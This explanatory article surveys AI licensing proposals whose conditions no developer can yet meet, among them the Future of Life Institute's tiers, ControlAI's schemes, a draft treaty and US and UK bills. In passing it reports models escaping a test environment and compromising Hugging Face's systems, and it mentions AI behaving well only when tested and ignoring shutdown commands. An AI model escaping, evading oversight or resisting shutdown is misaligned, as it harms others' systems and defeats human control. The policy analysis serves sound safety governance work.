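# AI licences with conditions no developer can yet meet

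## When a licence works as a ban

An AI licence is a permission that a company would have to get from a government before training or releasing an AI system above some level of capability or risk. Governments already require similar approval for airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the three US agencies that approve those products (the Federal Aviation Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission) as models for approving frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Normally a firm that does the required work and paperwork eventually gets its licence. Some proposals for AI would instead set conditions of safety, security or alignment that no company can meet at present. This is called an unobtainable licence. It would exist in law, but it would work as a ban for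 as long as no developer could meet its conditions.

### Licences, bans, pauses and reports

In US administrative law, a permit is one form of licence. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define it as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, reviewable by a court, to do something that a statute otherwise forbids. They place permits on a spectrum between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where the activity is not eligible for it. A general permit, closer to exemption, allows a whole class of activity unless the agency withdraws its approval. A specific permit, closer to prohibition, leaves the activity "prohibited until permitted", and each applicant has to submit extensive documentation and wait for a ruling. Licences for the most capable AI would be specific permits, and Biber and Ruhl remark that at the extreme a permit does not look much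 different from a prohibition.

An open prohibition names an activity and forbids it, with or without a procedure for lifting the ban. A moratorium is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a specified event occurs. Under a duty to report, the developer must tell the government what it is about to do, but may then do it.

One American bill contains three of these four measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it is still in committee. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a ban (an open prohibition) on AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It also describes a pause (a moratorium) on other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed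 and has written its safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would also need government authorisation (a licence) to develop or distribute advanced models.

A reporting requirement can become a licensing requirement in a few steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out a path on which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually may need the regulator's approval before they start. Only the last step would let the regulator block a training run by not replying, because until then developers could go ahead without an answer.

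In the US in late 2026, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, The Standard reports. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

### What the top tier has to show

Licensing proposals usually sort AI systems into tiers, with stricter rules at each step up and the hardest conditions for the top tier, which covers the most capable systems. Few would require a licence for every chatbot. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published one such set of tiers.

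Regulators need a measure for sorting AI systems, and they commonly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, and Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, set a US reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Like the AI Act, the Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10²⁵, and the new department's secretary would adjust the number every year. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, with stronger controls once a model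 can do certain dangerous things.

A licence can apply at more than one stage of AI development. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) distinguishes between assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. He warns against regulating deployment alone, because a thief could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before its developer has released it.

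The conditions for the top tier usually come in three kinds:

- *Security* conditions protect the model itself. They cover access controls, checks on insiders and hardware protection for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- *Safety* conditions concern the harm it could do. Testers measure its dangerous capabilities and try to make it misbehave, and the developer monitors it after release.
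- *Alignment evidence* is evidence that the system pursues the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is observing it. Good test results do not settle the matter, because a system able to recognise a test might behave well only there.

Many proposals ask the developer to combine all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways already require one before they grant a licence, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the developer has to show that the chance of the system causing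 an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year. For a weak system, the developer can simply argue that it is not capable of that much damage. For a strong one, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and either is far harder to show.

The reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence, on the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the change as a move from finding failures after the event to proving safety beforehand. Who bears the burden hardly matters when evidence is plentiful, because both sides can point to the same results. It matters a great deal when evidence is thin, because the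 same state of knowledge can let a system go ahead if the regulator must show danger, or keep it off if the developer must show safety.

### Five ways to make a licence unobtainable

**The condition is impossible in principle.** A statute might require a developer to prove that its system will never, in any circumstances, contribute to anyone's death. No engineer in any field could give that guarantee. The German legal scholar Peter Marburger argued in a lecture on nuclear and industrial law that complete safety does not exist, because human knowledge of nature is always incomplete, and that a legal demand for zero risk would amount to a ban on technology. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already faced a version of the question in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), after a farmer sued over a fast breeder reactor within a mile of his land. The judges read the Atomic Energy Act as allowing a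 licence even where nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. On the opposite reading, no reactor could have been licensed. The court left it to the executive to determine how much risk is acceptable.

**The condition is impossible to meet with present science.** An agency might require a readout of a model's goals, taken from its internal computations and reliable enough to rule out hidden ones, when nobody has a method for producing it. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A method for producing the readout is logically possible, though, so research could one day let developers meet the condition.

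**A condition can be possible to meet but ruinously expensive.** Suppose every training run had to take place in a purpose-built underground data centre that cost more than the finished model could ever earn. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, notes that safety demands can rise until a plant is unprofitable and its owner shuts it. He thought this could be good in a single case, since the risk falls too, but bad where society cannot do without the product. Biber and Ruhl observe that the fixed costs of a permit weigh most on small firms, so a condition that is merely expensive for a large company could be a ban for a start-up.

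**The condition is too vague for anyone to know when it is met.** A law might reserve licences for systems "in harmony with human values" when nobody in the agency, the industry or the courts can say which systems those are. Vague wording alone does not turn a licence into a ban. The German nuclear statute requires the precautions that are necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, and the Constitutional Court accepted the phrase, reasoning that rigid rules would be a step backwards for safety. Agencies and courts could fill in the meaning as the science moved because reactor engineers had a body of knowledge to draw on. Buhl and colleagues found the methods for AI safety cases too new for best practice to be established, so an AI regulator would have much less knowledge to use.

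**The condition depends on a body that does not exist or will not act.** A parliament could require the signature of a national AI inspectorate and then never fund any inspectors. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill carries a little of this risk, since a government that wanted to prolong it would only have to leave posts in the new department empty. In such cases the developer can do nothing to meet the condition, however good its evidence.

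A real scheme can combine several of these, and its authors may not have noticed which ones they wrote in.

### One applicant under three laws

An imaginary developer, Harrow, wants to train a top-tier AI system and tries to do so in three countries. The first openly prohibits it. The second requires a licence that is unobtainable with present science, because Harrow must show in a safety case that the risk of mass death is below one in ten million a year, and nobody knows how to show that for a system this capable. The third has a strict but obtainable licence, with published tests, a demanding security standard and a two-year review.

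In 2027 Harrow has no licence under any of the three laws. Under the open prohibition, it cannot apply for one. Under the unobtainable licence, it can apply, but the agency rejects the application for lack of evidence. Under the reachable licence, it is still waiting for the review to finish. Someone who looked only at which systems were running that year could not tell the three laws apart.

Suppose that by 2032 researchers have found a sound way to estimate the risk, independent teams have reproduced it, and Harrow's new system passes.

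Under the open prohibition, no official can grant permission. Harrow has to persuade lawmakers to repeal or amend the ban, and what sways a majority could be the evidence, but it could equally be jobs, a foreign rival or a recent accident. Lawmakers can ignore the new method without giving a reason, and they could have lifted the ban in 2029 without any evidence. Germany has had both kinds of rule in a single section of its Atomic Energy Act. The section once required a nuclear power station to take the precautions that the state of science called for. Now the authorities may not license any new ones, however good the design, as the environment ministry (BMUV) explains in *Constitution and Laws*.

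Under the unobtainable licence, Harrow files its safety case and an agency has to rule on whether the evidence meets the condition, a much narrower question than the one before a parliament. If the agency refuses, Harrow can ask a court to review the refusal, but it may still lose. Biber and Ruhl include discretion in their definition of a permit, and in the Kalkar case the German judges declined to replace the government's assessment of an uncertain technology with their own. They did hold that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm grows. So the decision passes to officials who have a written standard and a good deal of room in applying it. Because nobody has ever met the condition, their ruling also settles what its words mean, for instance how many independent teams are enough.

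Under a licence whose conditions developers can meet, 2032 is an ordinary year. Harrow probably got its permission in 2029, and the agency can draw on its earlier decisions. The new method may change the terms of the next licence.

Better evidence can get Harrow a licence, as the law seems to promise, only if the obstacle is the state of the science. If the law demands zero risk, no evidence is enough, and the law is openly a ban. If the condition is vague, the result depends on who runs the agency that year. If the agency was never set up, nobody can review the application. If the obstacle is cost, Harrow needs a cheaper way to comply or a richer owner.

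Disputes over this design centre on three questions. The first is whether it is honest. A fair test is whether the people who wrote the conditions would accept evidence that met them or look for new ones. The second is whether it is mainly a way to win agreement, since someone who never wants such a system built and someone who wants one by 2032 can sign the same text while expecting opposite results. The third is whether officials can keep to the conditions when a developer that has already spent a great deal of money brings evidence that looks nearly good enough.

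## What published schemes ask of the most capable AI

Harrow's chances in 2032 would depend on the wording of the law. Only some of the schemes that campaigners, researchers and legislators have published since early 2025 create licences. Others impose outright bans or pause development until a government has taken some action, and one includes both a licence and a prohibition, on adjacent lines of the same table.

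### A proof or an argument

That table comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), which appeared in February of that year. The institute sorts systems by three properties which, in its view, together make up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person:

- *Autonomy* is strong if the system performs many-step tasks or takes complex real-world actions without significant human oversight.
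- *Generality* is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn a good deal more.
- *Intelligence* is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A system's tier, from 0 to 3, is the number of strong properties it has. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, beats any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it belongs in Tier 1. OpenAI's GPT-3 also belongs in Tier 1, because it could attempt almost any task but did most of them badly. The institute put OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, in Tier 2.

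Tier 3 probably covers systems that exist now, although the institute wrote in February 2025 that only human beings combined all three properties. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Mondaq, 2026). Models that can do this without anyone directing them are strongly autonomous by the institute's definition, and o3 was already strong in the other two properties.

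The requirements become stricter with each tier, starting from none at Tier 0. A Tier 1 system needs safety audits by national authorities before deployment, including attempts by testers to make it misbehave. The institute calls this a qualitative guarantee. The developer of a Tier 2 system must register it before training and, before deployment, submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, which is a quantitative guarantee. The institute compares this with American nuclear plants, whose operators must present a study putting the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million.

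Under Tier 3, a national authority must approve the developer's safety and security plan before training starts. Before deployment, the developer must submit a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. The specification must include cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use. The proof must also show that the system will never resist being turned off.

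Authorities in each country where people can use the system must separately certify the proof. The proof is due only at deployment, so a developer with an approved plan could train a Tier 3 system, fail to produce the proof, and be left with a model that it may not release but still has to guard.

The institute does not claim that developers could produce such a proof for today's neural networks. On whether AGI is controllable, it says in part, "we have no idea how to control it". It hopes that AI systems will soon write ordinary code together with proofs about that code, and that companies will deploy the code instead of the network. This would give developers a route to permission, but for a different kind of product from the one the leading companies sell.

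A month later, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, published a longer version, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and to superintelligence, by which he means AI far beyond human ability, and for building controllable tools instead. The tiers in the essay's *Appendixes* have the same triggers, and Tier 3 again needs an approved plan before training. Before deployment, though, Aguirre asks for a safety case instead of a proof. It must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below authorised levels, and that the system meets the institute's four specifications and one more, "alignment with human values".

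Whether a scheme requires a proof or a safety case affects who could make the licence obtainable. People can dispute whether a proof's specification is the right one, but no official can accept a proof that fails. For a safety case, a developer can combine test results, limits on what the system can reach, monitoring and statistical estimates, and the authority judges whether they are enough. The authority also sets the authorised level of risk. A developer might be able to make the case this year if that level were one in a hundred, but nobody would know how to begin if it were one in ten million a year, the figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. So a regulator could make Tier 3 licences obtainable under Aguirre's table by raising the authorised risk, while under the institute's table somebody has to produce the proof or change the law. The added demand for alignment with human values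 could make a licence harder to obtain, because a regulator who wanted to refuse could always find it unmet.

Aguirre is not quite consistent about timing. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he says developers of the most capable AI would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development, but in his table they would need only an approved plan at that stage.

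Aguirre would also use the safety case to exempt developers from strict liability. Because regulations take time to write, he would first make the developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable for any harm, which means that a victim need not show that anyone was at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer would escape strict liability if an agency, or an auditor with the agency's credentials, approved its safety case. Aguirre hopes that the expected damages will lead companies to hold off building full AGI until they can make it trustworthy, without an agency having to refuse a licence.

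### How far away the 10²⁷ cap is

Both tables have a Tier 4 for systems that use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running. Training and deploying these systems are both "prohibited pending internationally agreed lift of compute cap". Tier 4 is a moratorium rather than an unobtainable licence, because developers have nothing to apply for and only governments can lift the cap, by agreement with each other.

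The institute's table does not say when governments should agree to lift the cap. Aguirre imagines an international agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if that were safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". So he dropped proof of safety from Tier 3 but suggests it as a possible relaxation condition for Tier 4, meaning a stated condition that loosens a restriction once met.

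When the two tables appeared, the cap was above every model whose size anyone had estimated. In September 2025 the largest published estimate for a single model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. If it grows fivefold, the time t in years until the largest model reaches the cap follows from

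5 × 10²⁶ × 5ᵗ = 10²⁷, so 5ᵗ = 2 and t = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43.

The compute used in the largest training run would double in a little over five months, or in six months if it grows fourfold a year. At either rate, the largest run would have crossed the cap in February or March 2026 and reached 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least twice the cap, by September 2026.

This is only an extrapolation. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say whether they are above or below the threshold. Companies can also use new chips to run models instead of training bigger ones, in which case the trend would overstate the size of the largest training run.

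Aguirre would count the compute used for data preparation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the large model's compute would count toward the small model's total. Trial runs that people look at and discard would not count. A model could therefore exceed the cap even if its developer describes a final run well below it.

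The speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is about the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI, working on one system. Scher and colleagues take each H100 to perform 990 trillion operations a second.

If the leading models have crossed the cap, they would be prohibited whatever their developers could show, and the Tier 3 licence, with its proof of controllability, would matter only for smaller systems. Aguirre describes his caps as "adjustable as appropriate", so they could be raised or lowered.

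### Licences beside a list of forbidden abilities

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, proposes a scheme centred on licensing, with a much lower threshold. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn national AI safety institutes, which now mainly do research and testing, into regulators that issue three types of licence.

The *training licence* applies above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the Tier 4 cap. The applicant must present a detailed plan for reducing risks, in line with what companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risk is unacceptable. The *compute licence* applies to cloud providers and data centres that can run more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a hundred H100s. They must track their hardware and know who their customers are. Developers who build on a licensed model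 need an *application licence*, which they get automatically unless their changes make the model significantly more capable.

None of this looks out of reach for a large company. The hard part is a separate list of four prohibitions, which also apply to models too small to need a licence:

- AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which ControlAI describes as robust arguments that the AI will not use the capabilities of concern.
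- A system must not be able to escape its designated environment. It must not reach outside systems or networks either, even with authorisation, if the regulator deems the degree or scope unsafe.
- AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.

Only the safety case requires evidence from the developer. Outside access is left to the regulator's judgement, and ControlAI offers no procedure for AI that surpasses people or improves other AI. A developer could therefore hold a valid training licence and still break the law with the model it trained. The regulator could then withdraw the licence, delete the system and pursue criminal charges against the company.

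An AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and capabilities that matter for licensing, with advice from a group of scientists, and could order a shutdown. In ControlAI's American version, the regulator is an independent agency led by commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. At most half plus one of them may come from either party. The appointment process matters because so much depends on the thresholds and capabilities the board chooses.

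ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, includes licences for large models in a programme of several phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately adopt laws and build institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions so that the controls do not collapse because of rivalry between states or rogue developers. Safe development of transformative AI comes only after these two phases. The Phase 0 licences are for systems well short of superintelligence, and no company can get permission to develop superintelligence during the 20 years, however good its application.

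### A ceiling below existing models

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Their draft treaty of November 2025 has the lowest thresholds of any scheme here. They define superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, anyone who develops AI over its limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

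The signatories would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the Tier 4 cap. This threshold was set slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, and by the proposal's count, 50 to 100 models were already over it. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need a permit, and the treaty says in some detail how to get one:

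1. The country where the run will take place reports it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's agency, with all the code and data and an estimate of the total compute.
2. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
3. Inspectors for both countries approve in writing before training begins, and either side can refuse or ask for changes.
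4. The agency may monitor the run and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

Under the treaty, training runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission. To stop developers from hiding large runs among small ones, the treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but could perform 10²² in a week.

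The agency can authorise exceptions to the ceiling for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, and some of these may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. It can also propose changing the ceiling itself. In an emergency the Director-General can change it alone for 30 days. Otherwise an Executive Council decides. At first its only members are the United States and China, and each has a veto.

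Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the restrictions altogether. These may include a field of alignment research that has solved alignment-related problems for years, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave open details such as how many years are enough and whose consensus counts. They think the halt could last for decades.

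These conditions require results from a whole research field and from governments, which no company could deliver alone. The treaty also restricts research into better AI algorithms, to keep that research from making the compute limits useless. How quickly alignment researchers could build a track record would depend a lot on how generously the agency granted the exception for safety evaluations.

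### Two bills in Congress

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

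The word "match" sets a lower bar than the press reports, which describe AI that surpasses people. The sponsors seem not to have settled on one description, since the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also uses "surpass". The announcement extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, whereas in the summary the new agency supervises the removal of those abilities. The difference would matter a great deal to a company whose model had once ignored a shutdown command.

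The ban on superintelligence is permanent. The sponsors name no evidence, vote or date that would lift it, so even a developer with a perfect safety case would need a new act of Congress to build it. The pause on other advanced AI ends once the new agency is working and has its rules and a process for reviewing models, and developers can do nothing to speed that up. Tom's Guide reports that companies would still need authorisation for advanced models after that, but the sponsors leave the agency to decide what applicants must show.

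A person who breaks the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The sponsors had not yet introduced the bill when they announced it.

Sanders's other bill, which he promotes with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, restricts data centres rather than AI models. The 24 March draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling.

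Building could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity.
- Workers share in the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them.
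- New data centres do not raise household electricity bills or harm the environment, get no public subsidy and create union jobs, and the communities affected can reject them.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, so Congress, rather than an agency or court, would decide whether the other conditions are met. The first condition is itself a licensing system for AI, so the moratorium would end when licensing began.

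The findings at the start of the draft bill quote the Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025), in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Neither test is among the bill's conditions for resuming construction. The bill, which has not become law, would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

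Under this bill, a developer could keep training models in existing data centres for as long as the chips already there were enough. Of the 2026 American proposals mentioned so far, Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a plain licence, since it would require approval before a release without banning anything by name.

### The British bill

ControlAI also wrote the British bill, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. Unlike the group's regulator proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains no licence for superintelligence.

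The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing such a system intentionally or recklessly would be a crime, and so would deploying or operating one. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could have to pay £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

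The kind of safety work that would win a developer a licence under Aguirre's table would hardly help a defendant here. A person charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not plead that the work was meant to bring benefits or followed a voluntary safety code. In a recklessness case, the court would consider the developer's extra precautions, but it would disregard any meant to manage the risks of superintelligence instead of preventing its development.

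The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. It would make AI research a crime if an AI system substantially carries it out, unless a person approves the aims and methods before each important stage. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop high-risk technology such as weapons. For example, developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding these abilities in training.

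The Home Secretary could issue emergency directions for up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no rule. Britain would also have to seek an international ban. The draft contains no power to exempt a developer from the prohibition on superintelligence.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, meaning one proposed by an individual MP and not by the government. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support it but is looking at narrower measures on national security. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

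### The schemes side by side

In the last column, "present developer" means a leading AI company in late 2026.

| Scheme | Trigger | Conditions | Who decides | Route to permission | Could a present developer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Tier 3 | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence | Approved plan before training; formal verification before deployment | National authorities, in every country of use | Yes | Perhaps to train, not to deploy |
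| Aguirre, Tier 3 | The same | Approved plan before training; safety case before deployment, including alignment with human values | National authorities, in every country of use | Yes | Depends on the risk level the authority sets |
| Tier 4 in both tables | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | None that a developer can meet | Governments, by international agreement | No | No |
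| ControlAI, training licence | Over 10²⁵ FLOP; prohibitions apply at any size | Risk plan, safety case, none of the forbidden abilities | Regulator and its AI Safety Board | Yes, except for superintelligence and AI that improves AI | Only for a system clear of all four prohibitions |
| Scher and colleagues, permit | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Full disclosure, approved techniques, monitoring | American and Chinese inspectors | Yes | Yes, for models smaller than today's leading ones |
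| Scher and colleagues, ban | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | An exception for a safe purpose, or an end to the restrictions | Treaty agency, under American and Chinese vetoes | Only through exceptions | Not for a general-purpose model |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | None | Congress, by changing the law | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Other advanced AI | A working regulator with rules and a review process | The new federal agency | Yes, after the pause | Not until the agency is ready |
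| U.S. Senate data-centre bill | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | New laws on AI approval, workers and data centres | Congress | No individual permits | No, but existing sites can go on running |
| ControlAI's British bill | AI able to overpower or evade the British state; automated AI research | None | Courts, with rules from the Home Secretary | No | No |

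## The case that developers should have to prove safety first

Most of these schemes would refuse a licence to a leading AI company that applied today. Their defenders do not consider this a flaw. In their view, a government decides how much harm it will accept from a technology, and the developer must then show that its system stays within that limit. If no developer can, the obstacle is the state of the technology, and it will disappear once someone solves the problem.

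Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* contains the transcript of a late 2025 debate that covered this argument at length. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser.

### A law that never mentions superintelligence

Ball argued that a ban on superintelligence has to define it, and that any definition would also cover systems people want. Tegmark answered that the law needs no definition, because safety standards for other products do without one. An inspector checks a restaurant's kitchen before it opens, for example. Similarly, if credible experts think an AI system could cause harm, its developer would have to satisfy an agency that it will not. The developer might have to show that the system won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons or, for a very powerful system,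 that people can keep it under control. If the company cannot make a convincing case that its product will not overthrow the US government, the agency would reject the product until the company can.

Lawmakers would list the harms that society will not accept. The company would define its terms, put numbers on the harms and benefits, and persuade independent experts who have no money at stake. It could also choose its own method. Tegmark imagined a drug company with a good antibiotic that contains lead. If the company has trouble showing that the lead is safe, it can try the drug without the lead.

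Tegmark thinks developers should have to prove safety first because society cannot learn from some mistakes. Introducing seatbelts and speed limits after many people had died worked for cars, but nobody would sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulate them after the first war. Ball pointed out that a company that releases a dangerous system is already liable in court. Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone were dead, and Ball conceded that lawsuits handle such extreme risks badly. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, rests on the same point, that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay for the harm afterwards.

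Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. Under such a law, a protein-folding program could get a licence routinely, but a system whose developer could not make that case would be refused. Somebody would still have to decide which experts are plausible and which systems need to apply, so the definition problem would not go away entirely. But a mistake in those decisions would be less serious than a mistake in a ban, because a harmless system that fell under the rule by accident could still get its licence.

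### Russell's number and "affirmative safety"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has long argued for the same burden of proof. In a written statement to the US Senate, he said that before releasing a system, developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that it is safe.

In September 2026 Russell applied this to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the pace of AI progress. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Russell's article in the Guardian, gives his comparison with aircraft. A new aircraft flies only when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. Russell compares slowing down to gain time for safety work to Boeing bringing out a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time.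 He wants the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system to be about one in 100 million a year.

He derives this from nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. Because extinction is worse, he sets its acceptable risk lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He concludes that present AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies a present risk of about one in a thousand a year. The same article quotes much higher figures from executives, 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google and 20 per cent from Elon Musk, though they are not annual figures.

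In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024) turned the idea into a procedure. The regulator picks the categories of risk and sets a threshold for each, and the developer has to present evidence that its activities keep the risks below those thresholds. The paper's illustrative thresholds are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a widespread loss of control or a major attack with AI-enabled biological weapons, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. The paper does not give a period for these figures, so they are hard to compare with Russell's. If they are annual, the limit on loss of control would be a thousand times looser than his.

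A developer could offer technical evidence about how the model behaves, what goes on inside it and how it was trained. The regulator could also ask about information security, safety culture and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues emphasise understanding. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned, writing about the Challenger disaster, that a fault which had not yet caused a catastrophe might still do so next time unless engineers completely understood it.

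In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose the same burden of proof. They would prohibit development above a compute threshold unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. They criticise company policies that rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, because these let a company carry on until a test finds something wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would apply the rule even inside a single central project, whose technical teams would have to make a safety case to its board before passing each of a series of thresholds.

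### What the FDA did not know about thalidomide

Tegmark used thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave pregnant women for morning sickness, to explain why a list of forbidden injuries would not work. A rule against drugs that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would allow a drug that causes them to be born without kidneys. The Food and Drug Administration instead has companies run trials and count all the side effects.

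However, he got the history wrong when he told Ball that the drug was given to women in the US and that over 100,000 American babies were born without limbs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected children worldwide. The accurate history supports his argument better, because the US had not approved the drug.

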